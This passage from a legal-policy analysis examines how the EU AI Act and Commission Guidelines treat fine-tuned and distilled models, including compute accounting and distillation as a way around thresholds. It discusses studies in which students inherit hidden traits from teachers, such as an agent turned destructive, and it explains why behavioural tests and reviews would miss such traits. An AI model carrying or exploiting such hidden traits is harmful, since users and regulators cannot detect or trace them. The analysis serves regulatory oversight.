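The shop might still be a provider if the habit itself were a significant change, however little compute it took, but the underlying test refers to generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A tendency to delete customers' files is not a change in generality or capabilities, since the model could already delete files. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, which an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have. A habit can therefore be dangerous to the model's users without counting as a significant change in any of the three.

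The teacher's developer is no better placed to answer for the inherited habit. It neither developed nor released the assistant, and the habit may not even have been a property of its model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the law distinguishes poorly between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components such as the interface. On that definition, the fondness for owls in the original experiment began as a property of the teacher's system, because it came from a sentence in the prompt, and became a property of the student model when training put it in the student's parameters. A setting in one company's product can become a property of another company's model this way, and accurate documentation of the teacher model would not mention it.

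If A's model has no systemic risk, A's duties cover only its own work and training data, not what others might do with the weights. A's documentation describes a model without the habit, so a company that downloads the shop's version and relies on that documentation will be misinformed.

The position may be different if A's model is a systemic-risk model. The European Commission argues that a company making a large modification should take on the Article 55 duties because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a change will affect the systemic risk. This implies that A can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and must allow for them in its own risk assessment. The Guidelines do not state this inference, but without it nobody would be responsible for small changes to the most capable open models.

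A can expect people to fine-tune its model on the outputs of commercial models, because the practice is common and cheap, but it can't know which teacher model they will choose or what traits that teacher has. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. So A could reasonably test a few typical modifications, but it couldn't rule out a specific inherited trait.

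### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission presents the rule as a balance between innovation and regulation. Most companies can build on existing models without new paperwork, and the few that become providers describe only their own changes. The rule also offers legal certainty, because a company can use simple arithmetic to work out whether it will become a provider before it starts training, without testing anything.

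This argument is stronger because so many companies are involved. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. If every company that modifies a model had to meet the full duties of a provider, the AI Office could not supervise them all, and compliance costs would burden the smallest firms most.

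The European Commission also accepts that the rule may have to change. It expects few modifications to meet the criterion now, but more to meet it as companies use more compute for them. It has promised to review the Guidelines in light of practical experience, enforcement and court decisions, and it may amend or withdraw them. It could change the fraction without a change to the Act, because the fraction appears only in the Guidelines.

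These are good reasons to have a simple rule, but weaker reasons to have this particular one. The Commission expects a model modified with a third of its original compute to have changed significantly, and it is probably right. But the rule also depends on the assumption that a model modified with much less compute will not have changed significantly, which looks wrong even for capabilities. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning, one of these techniques, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The assumption is even weaker for behaviour, since 145 short plans were enough to make an agent destructive.

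### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could instead compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues worked out how a regulator might do this. They wrote as outside experts, so their study does not represent the Commission's position. They accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, and leave the threshold to policymakers.

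A regulator also cannot apply the Act's test for high-risk AI systems unchanged. A change to such a system is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to compare against. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), identifies the same obstacle for general-purpose systems such as chat assistants, which lack an assessed starting point.

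The measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer is the capability profile. Testers score the original and the altered model on four broad abilities. As Sun and colleagues summarise them, these are finding and attending to the relevant information, understanding and composing language, learning abstract concepts, and reasoning with numbers and logic. The testers then add up the differences:

d = |C_o1 − C_a1| + |C_o2 − C_a2| + |C_o3 − C_a3| + |C_o4 − C_a4|

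Here C_o1 is the original model's score on the first ability and C_a1 is the altered model's. If the scores go from (5, 4, 4, 3) to (5, 4, 3, 4), the distance is 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this sum over the largest single difference because it tracks successive changes. If one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and the next raises it by another 0.5, the distances add up to 1. A regulator could use this when several companies modify a model in turn, at least where their changes do not cancel each other out.

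Their other direct measure compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Its name is Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same average accuracy would reach. If every question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.7, c_exp is 0.7 × 0.7 for agreeing on the right answer plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 for agreeing on a wrong one, or 0.52. If c_obs is 0.76, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a regulator would treat the altered model as new if its κ fell below some limit.

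Setting that limit would be tricky because the score also depends on how confident the models are. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of the three wrong answers on every question, its observed agreement with an identical copy of itself is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. This equals the agreement expected by chance, so κ is zero. A regulator would have to measure how far the altered model's score against the original falls below the original's score against itself, which may be far below 1.

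Testing every modified model would take a fair amount of work, so the study also considers indicators that are easier to measure, including the cost of the modification, its compute, and the amount and variety of data. For distillation it adds "teacher model features", the only point in the framework where the teacher matters, but it does not specify which features. To find out whether an indicator works, researchers would systematically modify several models, measure how much each capability profile changes, and check whether the indicator predicts the change. They would have to do this separately for each method. LoRA, for instance, needs less compute than training all the weights, so the same compute may produce different amounts of change.

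### Whether behavioural tests would catch an inherited trait

A capability profile would almost certainly miss it. A fondness for owls does not affect any of the four abilities, and more harmful habits appear not to either. The agent that Dang and colleagues made destructive still did about as well as the original model on knowledge and mathematics, so the distance between the two profiles would have been close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the profile partly because it ignores narrow changes, since they did not want a model to count as new just because it had improved at a few tasks.

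CAPA has a better chance, depending on the questions. On general knowledge tests, the shop's assistant and A's model would probably give similar answers. But if the tester asked what to do with the account of a customer who had broken the terms of service, and offered deletion, suspension, archiving and flagging as options, a destructive habit should lower their agreement. The formula requires one option to be correct, so the tester could declare a reversible action correct for the account question. A question about a favourite animal has no correct answer, so it would need a variant of the measure for fixed categories, which Pacchiardi and colleagues mention but do not test.

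The bigger problem is that someone has to think of testing for a trait. A test set that covers account management would not reveal a prejudice against customers with foreign names, and vice versa. The test also has to be run under the right conditions. A tester who questioned the Qwen student that preferred wolves under the wrong system prompt would have seen almost no sign of that preference.

Even a clear drop in agreement would not show that the teacher was the cause. The owl experiments needed a control student to show that, and the shop can't train one because it bought its replies from a commercial service and has no version of the teacher without the habit. It may not even know that the habit exists. It could train a second copy of A's model on replies from a different teacher, but the two students would then differ in many other ways.

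Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise part of the gap. They note that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile. They think this matters more for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk than for deciding whether it is general-purpose, and they leave it for future work. If researchers judge the paper's easier-to-measure indicators by how well they predict changes in capability, they may discard features of the teacher as useless. Yet the experiments suggest that one of these features, whether the teacher and student share their starting weights, is among the best predictors of whether a hidden trait will pass to the student. Researchers might well keep it if they used the same protocol to predict changes in propensity.

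### Proposals to regulate modifiers

Some legal scholars would keep the compute threshold and add a second test. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, comments on the AI Office's consultation proposal, which already contained the one-third figure. They object that even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow data starts to behave badly in general, as Cloud and colleagues' teacher did after training on insecure code. They consider treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests show otherwise. They think this would fit the Act's risk-based logic, but smaller companies often lack the means to run such tests.

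One proposed compromise is "compute and consequence scanning". A company below the compute threshold would carry out a short, structured review of what could go wrong with its modified model and who would be harmed. If the review found a major risk, the company would become a provider however little compute it had used. The full Article 55 duties would apply only if the risk was systemic. Proponents also want lighter duties between the two extremes, so that a company making a minor change would have to document its analysis but not test the model before release.

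This would work for visible traits, since a shop that trained its assistant on replies full of insults would have to notice them. But when Hacker and Holweg apply the test to fine-tuning, they look mainly at what the data contains. Well-curated industrial data passes, but hate speech and data with a known bias fail. The shop's filtered replies about sofa deliveries would pass too, and so would a list of numbers from a misaligned model. To catch a hidden trait, a reviewer would have to check which model generated the data and what is known about that model's behaviour.

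They would also have companies run the same tests on the original and modified models, and blame the modifier if only the modified model misbehaves. The shop could easily run these tests, since A's weights are public. The comparison is well suited to a dispute between A and the shop, because it would show that A's model didn't have the habit. But it leaves out the teacher, so the shop would be blamed for anything its model picked up from the teacher. That may be fair, since the shop chose the teacher, but it doesn't help the shop find out what went wrong.

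It is also uncertain how Hacker and Holweg would classify the shop. They regard fine-tuning with minor adjustments as generally insubstantial, but they think distillation generally produces a new model and that whoever performs it has full provider duties. The shop has done both, since it fine-tuned A's model to reproduce a teacher's replies. Hacker and Holweg's reasons for treating distillation separately include a "large novel training run", which suggests that they had bigger projects in mind than one pass over ten million tokens. Pacchiardi and colleagues list distillation as one of several kinds of fine-tuning. A rule that depended on the distinction would need a much clearer definition than either study offers.

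Hacker and Holweg also think, by analogy with the rules for high-risk systems, that a company which puts its own brand on someone else's general-purpose model should count as its provider, regardless of how much it changed the model. The shop would then be a provider if it named the assistant after itself, but not if it used an invented name such as SofaBot. Section 3.2 contains no such rule, and the name makes no difference to what the assistant inherited.

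Williams and colleagues are more cautious about regulating modifiers. Writing before the Guidelines appeared, they recommended starting with voluntary guidance, then requiring original developers to consider how others might modify their models, and imposing duties directly on modifiers only if harm from modified models showed that these were necessary. They acknowledge that many measures an original developer could take would be impractical for open models. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the data and cut off a customer, but A can do neither once the shop has downloaded the weights.

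A proposed filter would determine which modifiers take on direct duties when such duties become necessary. It would apply only to models that the law already regulates. A modifier would be covered if it knowingly or intentionally made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would then have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

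The filter works well for a company that deliberately strips out safety training, which takes very little compute and which the one-third rule misses completely. It would not catch the shop, because it depends heavily on what the modifier knows. The shop did not set out to alter any safeguards, A has no reason to warn it about another company's model, and its replies look harmless. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators might also set a compute limit, very high at first, and give the example of a tenth of the threshold for regulating the original model. With the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP, that limit would be 10^22 FLOP, about 20,000 times what the shop used.

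Another suggestion from Williams and colleagues might be more useful for inherited traits. They propose that anyone who modifies an AI model keep records of the original model and of how they changed it, similar to the records kept under EU food law. That law requires every business to be able to identify who supplied a product and whom it went to next, so that inspectors can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. The shop had two suppliers, A and the teacher's developer, and an investigator relying on a record that named only A would go to the wrong one.

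## A new model is trained from scratch on a stronger model's outputs

An AI company may prefer a model that isn't built on anyone else's weights. Suppose Company B starts from random weights and trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Eight trillion of the tokens come from web pages, books and code, and a much stronger model, the teacher, generated the other two trillion. B then releases its model in the EU under its own name.

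B is the provider of a new model, and the one-third rule doesn't apply because B hasn't modified an existing one. The training took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 42 times the level at which the Commission expects a language model to be general-purpose. B therefore has all the duties in Article 53, and they extend to everything B trained the model on. But Article 53 doesn't require B to look for traits that the student inherited from its teacher. B must assess the student's propensities only if the student is also a systemic-risk model.

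Because the student started from different weights than the teacher, most of the traits it inherits will be ones visible in the teacher's text. Two trillion tokens of that text contain the teacher's refusals, factual errors, political slant and way of describing itself, and the student learns these the same way it learns grammar. B's engineers can filter out the habits they think of, but they can't read all the text to find the others.

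### Which computation counts

The European Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities toward the systemic-risk threshold, including compute that did not update the student's weights. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the cumulative amount includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as synthetic data generation.

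Annex A.1 of the Guidelines applies this rule to particular cases. Besides the student's own training, B has to count:

- the computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including any text that B generated and then discarded
- the computation that went into any existing weights B reuses, whether it merges them, averages them or starts its training from them

B can leave out:

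- the computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the computation used to train the parent model in distillation, even where the parent and the student are the same model
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the student's answers
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- experiments that helped only because people learned something from them, including failed attempts to generate useful data

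B must count the compute used to generate the two trillion tokens with the teacher, unless the text is public. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher.

The Commission doesn't explain why it leaves out the teacher's training compute, which under the general rule surely contributed to the student's capabilities. But a rule that counted all of it would be hard to apply. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, any general-purpose model that learned from a few thousand of its replies would have that amount added to its own total and count as a systemic-risk model. A fairer rule would add only a share of the teacher's compute to each student's total, but it isn't obvious how to calculate that share.

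If B starts from the teacher's weights, the teacher's training compute does count toward B's total. If that compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, B would be over the threshold before its own training began. This rule fits the number-sequence experiments rather well, since hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same starting weights. The fit is probably a coincidence, because the Commission doesn't mention the connection and its rule on reused weights concerns capabilities.

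The annex doesn't clearly separate discarded data, which counts, from failed experiments, which don't. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them all to find those 10. If the developer had thrown away all 100 and started again with a better prompt, the first batch would look like a failed experiment. A company that generates text in many rounds, keeping a little from some and nothing from others, therefore has a lot of freedom in how it describes them.

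It is also unclear whether a teacher's computation counts when the teacher processes text that people wrote and supplies its probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. The teacher generates no text in this case, and the annex doesn't mention it. Under the general rule, the computation seems to count, because it contributes directly to the student's capabilities and is not part of the teacher's training.

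### B's total

Writing or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, a conventional figure for which the Commission gives no formula of its own. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones matter here. If the teacher has 400 billion active parameters, writing two trillion tokens takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

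Adding this to the 4.2 × 10^24 for the student's own training gives 5.8 × 10^24, a little over half the systemic-risk threshold. The total depends considerably on how B obtained the text.

| How B made its student | Added to the student's own 4.2 × 10^24 | Total in FLOP | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text is public | nothing | 4.2 × 10^24 | no |
| The text is private and B kept all of it | 1.6 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 | no |
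| B kept one sample in three | 4.8 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | no |
| B kept one sample in four | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | yes |
| B kept one sample in ten | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | yes |
| B kept all of it, and the teacher also gave probabilities for the other eight trillion tokens | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | probably |
| B kept all of it, and started from existing weights that took 6.3 × 10^24 to train | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes |

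It makes sense to count discarded answers, because a developer that keeps only the best answer in ten gets better training text, and its student will probably be more capable than one trained on unselected text. The exception for public data has no such justification, because B would get the same student, with the same abilities and inherited habits, from the same two trillion tokens whether or not they were public.

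The Commission made the exception because synthetic text on the open web "may be indistinguishable" from other public text, so a developer that collects web pages can't know which ones a model wrote. That reason doesn't apply to a company that generated the text itself, yet the annex doesn't exclude such a company from the exception if it publishes its synthetic dataset and then trains on it. It's also unclear whether publishing the tenth that B kept would remove the other nine tenths from the total. Recital 111 has no exception for public data, so a court might not accept this use of the annex's exception.

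The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has a different problem, because the Commission counts only computation that updates the weights. Suppose B trains a one-billion-parameter model only on the same two trillion tokens of teacher text, which takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text took about 130 times as much computation, but none of that counts towards this threshold. B's model would fall outside Chapter V unless it was, exceptionally, capable of a wide range of tasks.

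### Text from another company's model

This calculation assumes that B knows the teacher's size and how many tokens it generated. If B bought the text through an API, it probably doesn't know how many active parameters the teacher has, because developers often keep that secret. Many models also generate long hidden reasoning before they answer, and the customer may see only a summary of it or nothing. On a plain reading of the annex, the computation for those hidden tokens counts, since the teacher used it to generate the data. If the teacher generated five hidden tokens for each one that B received, the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP becomes 9.6 × 10^24 and B's total rises to about 1.4 × 10^25.

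The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft approach published in April 2025, dealt with this more openly than the final text. It already counted synthetic data generation. It recognised that a developer using someone else's model might not know how many outputs the model's owner had rejected, and allowed "reasonable estimates" if the developer documented its method. The annex has no special rule for bought text, so the usual 30% margin applies and B must document its assumptions. That margin is generous for a company that runs its own teacher, but one that has to guess a teacher's undisclosed size could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

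Both exclusions are new in the July text. The consultation paper did not mention the parent model's training or make an exception for public data. In April, the AI Office proposed to presume that a model trained with at least 10^22 FLOP was general-purpose, which would have included B's one-billion-parameter student. The Commission later raised the threshold tenfold because several of the models used to set the lower figure came from academic and non-profit groups, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

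The timing also changed. The AI Office originally expected developers to estimate only their pre-training compute before the main run, then keep monitoring the total. The European Commission now asks them to estimate cumulative compute before the main run. The two figures are close for a model trained on web text, but for a student model whose developer kept one in ten generated samples, pre-training compute is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the cumulative total is 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

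### If B's total is over the threshold

B then has two weeks to notify the Commission. This period will usually start before the main training run because companies allocate their chips in advance. In the notification, B gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that number.

B can contest the classification in the same notification. It has a reasonable case if it kept only one sample in ten, because four fifths of its total compute went into generating text, most of which it discarded. The most useful evidence would be benchmark results showing that the student is well behind the leading models. B has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but B must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

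Inherited behaviour would matter little to this argument. The Commission doesn't accept that a provider can keep its model out of the class by reducing the risk, or planning to. If B claimed that its student had learned from a careful teacher to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission would probably treat this as a risk-reduction measure, which B could mention in its later safety work but not use to avoid that work. Inherited harmful behaviour wouldn't count against B at this stage either, as long as the student's capabilities were modest.

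### If B's total is under the threshold

The compute threshold only creates a presumption. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, however it acquired them. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". If B's student reaches that level with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, B has the safety duties of a systemic-risk provider from that moment.

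But B would have trouble finding out whether its student had reached that level. The Act refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the Commission is supposed to specify in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission can also use these acts to change the compute threshold. No such act seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so B has no official test to run.

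The Commission expects the required level of capability to rise as models improve, so a student that matches the best models of one year may be well behind by the next. Students also tend to be somewhat weaker than their teachers. A student of the world's strongest model may still be among "the most advanced models" or may just miss, and neither the Act nor the Guidelines specifies how far behind the strongest model it can be and still count.

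The duty to notify doesn't cover every provider of a systemic-risk model, at least as the European Commission reads it. Under the Guidelines, a provider must notify when its model meets a requirement that leads to the presumption of high-impact capabilities. According to a footnote, without a delegated act, the only such requirements are the compute threshold and the separate compute test for companies that modify a systemic-risk model. A student model below 10^25 FLOP meets neither. So B could provide a systemic-risk model, and have the other duties that come with it, without having to notify anyone.

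The wording of the Act arguably goes further. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities, not reaching a number of operations. On this reading, B would have to notify the Commission as soon as it knew that its student matched the leading models. The Court of Justice could adopt this reading, but until it does, the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following the Commission's own Guidelines.

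### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a student below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to judge whether the student's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users.

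Some of these criteria suit distilled models better than a compute threshold. A student trained on selected answers from a strong teacher has unusually good data for a model of its size, and it may reach many users because it is cheap to run. The word "impact" might even be read to cover a widely used student with a harmful inherited habit. However, the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a designation based mainly on a habit would be open to challenge.

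A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons. If the model already had high-impact capabilities and the provider failed to notify the Commission when it should have, the duties date from the moment the model met that condition, and the Commission can impose a fine. A developer that is unsure whether its student model has such capabilities therefore takes some risk by waiting to hear from the Commission.

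The Commission has to notice a student before it can designate it. B's technical documentation would help, but B has to provide it only on request. If B releases the model as open source, it doesn't have to prepare the documentation unless the model has systemic risk, and the documentation might have helped to establish that risk. The Commission could still demand information from B, but it would need some reason to ask. Its best-known inquiries so far concern companies much larger than B. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were about safety incidents.

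No designation of a model below the threshold seems to have become public by late November 2026. The best-developed argument for one is in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), which examines a family of models that design proteins. The paper puts ESM3's training compute at about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. It judges that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though it describes these ratings as subjective. It also points out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that the legislators had such models in mind.

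The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3, unlike B's student, fails the indicative test because it generates proteins rather than language, images or video. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They think the quickest remedy would be for the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model, preferably while also revising the Guidelines. They also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models that aren't general-purpose.

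The student model is plainly general-purpose, so the Commission could designate it without reinterpreting the Act. But a published description of ESM3's training and several papers about its risks have apparently not led to a decision. A student whose only unusual feature is the source of its training text would attract much less attention.

### Distillation as a way around the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) predicted much of this in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, before the Guidelines appeared. Compute thresholds depend on scaling laws, the observed relationship between a model's training compute and its performance. Distillation weakens that relationship because the student benefits from computation already spent on the teacher.

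They describe two ways for a developer to exploit this. It can use a model below the threshold to train a better one that also stays below, even though training an equally good model without a teacher would have exceeded the threshold. Or it can train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below. They call this unreleased teacher "incognito" and note that the strategy's success depends on whether regulators verify compute reports and examine models that stay inside the company.

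The Guidelines only partly close this gap. B has to count the compute used to generate private text with the teacher, which could add a lot to its total if B discards most of that text. But a developer that keeps most of the text adds little to its total, however much compute was used to train the teacher. If the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the total for B's student is still 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

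The amount of compute that distillation saves is less certain. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it reduces compute by a factor of up to about ten, but their examples vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. One small model took a fiftieth of the usual compute. Other examples measure how much smaller the student is than its teacher, not how much compute it took to reach equal ability. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these experiments weren't designed to measure savings and that better estimates would need more research.

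They propose two remedies. The first would regulate a student whenever its teacher was above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. The second would lower the threshold for distilled models to account for the compute that distillation saves, which in the EU would mean a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. B's student would fall under the second rule, and also under the first if its teacher was above 10^25 FLOP.

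The first remedy suits inherited traits better, because it makes the identity of the teacher legally relevant. B would have to identify the teacher and then evaluate the student. But the rule would need to set a minimum amount of training on a teacher's outputs. The web now contains so much chatbot text that almost any new language model has learned something from a leading one, so without a minimum the rule could put every general-purpose model in the top class. The rule would also miss bad traits that students can inherit from weaker teachers.

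The second remedy is easier to apply, since the regulator only has to know that distillation took place. But the regulator would still have to decide what counts as distillation. A fifth of B's training text came from a teacher model, and neither the Act nor the Guidelines indicates whether that makes B's model distilled.

Pistillo and Villalobos argued that either remedy would be manageable because few organisations were involved. By the end of 2024, fewer than 40 had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP. They added that the number might grow because distillation is cheap. A team of six had built one of the distilled models they cited.

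### Industry's objections

Some companies wanted the Commission to move in the opposite direction. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response to the April consultation paper, asks the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. The document doesn't name its author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry in June 2025.

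Microsoft argues that the compute used to generate a synthetic dataset has no direct connection to the data that ends up in training, because developers rarely use the whole dataset. It also says that calculating the compute for only the part they use is "technically infeasible". The final Guidelines make that calculation unnecessary by counting the compute for the whole dataset, including the data developers discard. They also exclude public data and failed experiments, which leaves developers with less to track, but developers must still count the compute they use to generate synthetic data.

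The objection is stronger for a company that buys text than for one that generates it. A company that runs its own teacher can estimate the total from its chips and the hours they ran. For the student whose developer kept one sample in ten, generating all the text took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the work takes about 9 million chip-hours, or more than 12,000 chips running for a month. Text generation is often less efficient than that, so the real figure would be higher. A company ought to know that it used this much chip time, even if it doesn't know which hours produced which paragraph.

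Microsoft also asked the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would put every version of B's student in the table below it. It wanted capability tests as an optional alternative to compute, and warned that a compute threshold risks "overlooking substantial performance gains" that developers achieve with relatively little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos make the same point about distillation. But an optional test wouldn't close the loophole they describe, because a developer whose student was below the compute threshold would have no reason to choose the test.

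Microsoft also feared that adding the compute for later changes to the original total would discourage small safety improvements, because a company just below the threshold would avoid any further training. If B found that its student had inherited an unwanted trait and removed it with 10 million tokens of corrective examples, the training would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the threshold, so only a developer almost exactly at the threshold would be affected.

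BSA (2025), a trade association of business software companies, complained that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may identify the wrong companies. Distilled models give some support to the second complaint, because the same student model can fall above or below the threshold depending on whether its training text was public, while a more capable student with a better teacher may stay below it.

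Much also depends on figures that only the developer has. Uuk reports that three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 to complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute. For a distilled student, inspectors would have to check the records of text generation as well as those of the training run, because discarded samples leave no trace in the finished model. The difference between keeping one sample in three and one in four was enough to move B's student across the threshold.

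## A developer distils its own leading model into a smaller one

The largest AI companies own their teacher models, so they don't need to buy text from one. Suppose Company C trains a leading model with 500 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. That takes about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model well inside the systemic-risk class. Six months later, C releases a cheaper student with 20 billion parameters. It trained the student from random weights on five trillion tokens, two trillion of which the leading model wrote. Generating that text and training the student took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total, roughly a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold.

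C is clearly responsible under the Act for any unwanted trait the student inherits from its teacher, because C is the provider of both models. C also has the teacher's weights, training data and test results, which neither the furniture shop nor Company B had. It is less clear what C must check, and that depends first on whether the student is a separate model.

### One model or two

The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run, whether before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. It defined the lifecycle this broadly because distillation, merging the weights of several models, and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

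In two simple cases, the distilled model belongs to the lifecycle of the model whose weights it started from. If C removes parameters from the leading model and then trains what is left to reproduce the original's answers, the result is downstream of the leading model's pre-training run, so it is still the leading model. If C takes a small model it already sells and fine-tunes it on the leading model's replies, the result is downstream of the small model's pre-training run, so it is still the small model.

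It is harder to say whether C's actual student is a new model. It had its own large pre-training run, which suggests that it is. But the Commission names distillation as one of the techniques by which a provider develops "a model", so a lawyer could argue that whatever C distils from its leading model is later development of that model. The compute rules don't settle the question, because they leave out the parent model's training in either case. Treating the student as a new model fits the definition of a lifecycle better, but the Guidelines give no example of a distilled student.

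The two readings lead to very different duties, mainly because one chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), on safety and security, applies only to systemic-risk models. The chapter requires companies that sign it to assess each of these models and send the AI Office a Model Report on the results.

| | Student is a version of the leading model | Student is a new model without systemic risk | Student is a new model with systemic risk |
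|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security chapter | applies | does not apply | applies |
| Safety assessment | an update, if the student undermines the earlier conclusions | none | a full assessment before release |
| Model Report | the leading model's, updated if necessary | none | its own, or a joint one |
| Documentation and training summary | the leading model's, kept up to date | its own | its own |

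On the first reading, C can't ignore the student just because it is weak. The chapter allows for many versions of one model, and an assessment has to cover all those that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few safeguards, and those that many people use. A student that is cheap to use could easily be in the last group. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an undisputed case of two versions, in which both products are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

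On the second reading, the chapter would not apply to C's student unless it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it. C would still have to document the student and publish its training summary, but would have no duty under the Code to test it for inherited habits. The chapter would still apply to the shrunken copy. This difference in treatment fits the experiments on hidden traits, since a shrunken copy keeps many of the teacher's weights. It fits less well with visible habits, which the 20-billion-parameter student can learn from the text just as easily.

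A company that wants to follow the chapter can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It adopts the Commission's lifecycle and lists occasions for quick, possibly automated tests, such as each doubling of effective compute, the end of each post-training phase, and before the model gets new tools. The list doesn't mention using the model to write another model's training data, though that might count as using the model "to run significant internal operations", which is listed. A developer could easily add it. Testing the teacher at that point would take less work than finding its traits in the student later.

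### What the Code requires C to check

The Code's 21 full signatories and xAI have accepted the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Alibaba, whose open models appear in many of the number-sequence experiments, aren't on the European Commission's list of signatories. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on when a distilled student counts as a new model.

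From here on, we assume that C has signed and that its student falls under the chapter, either as a version of the leading model or because C made it much larger.

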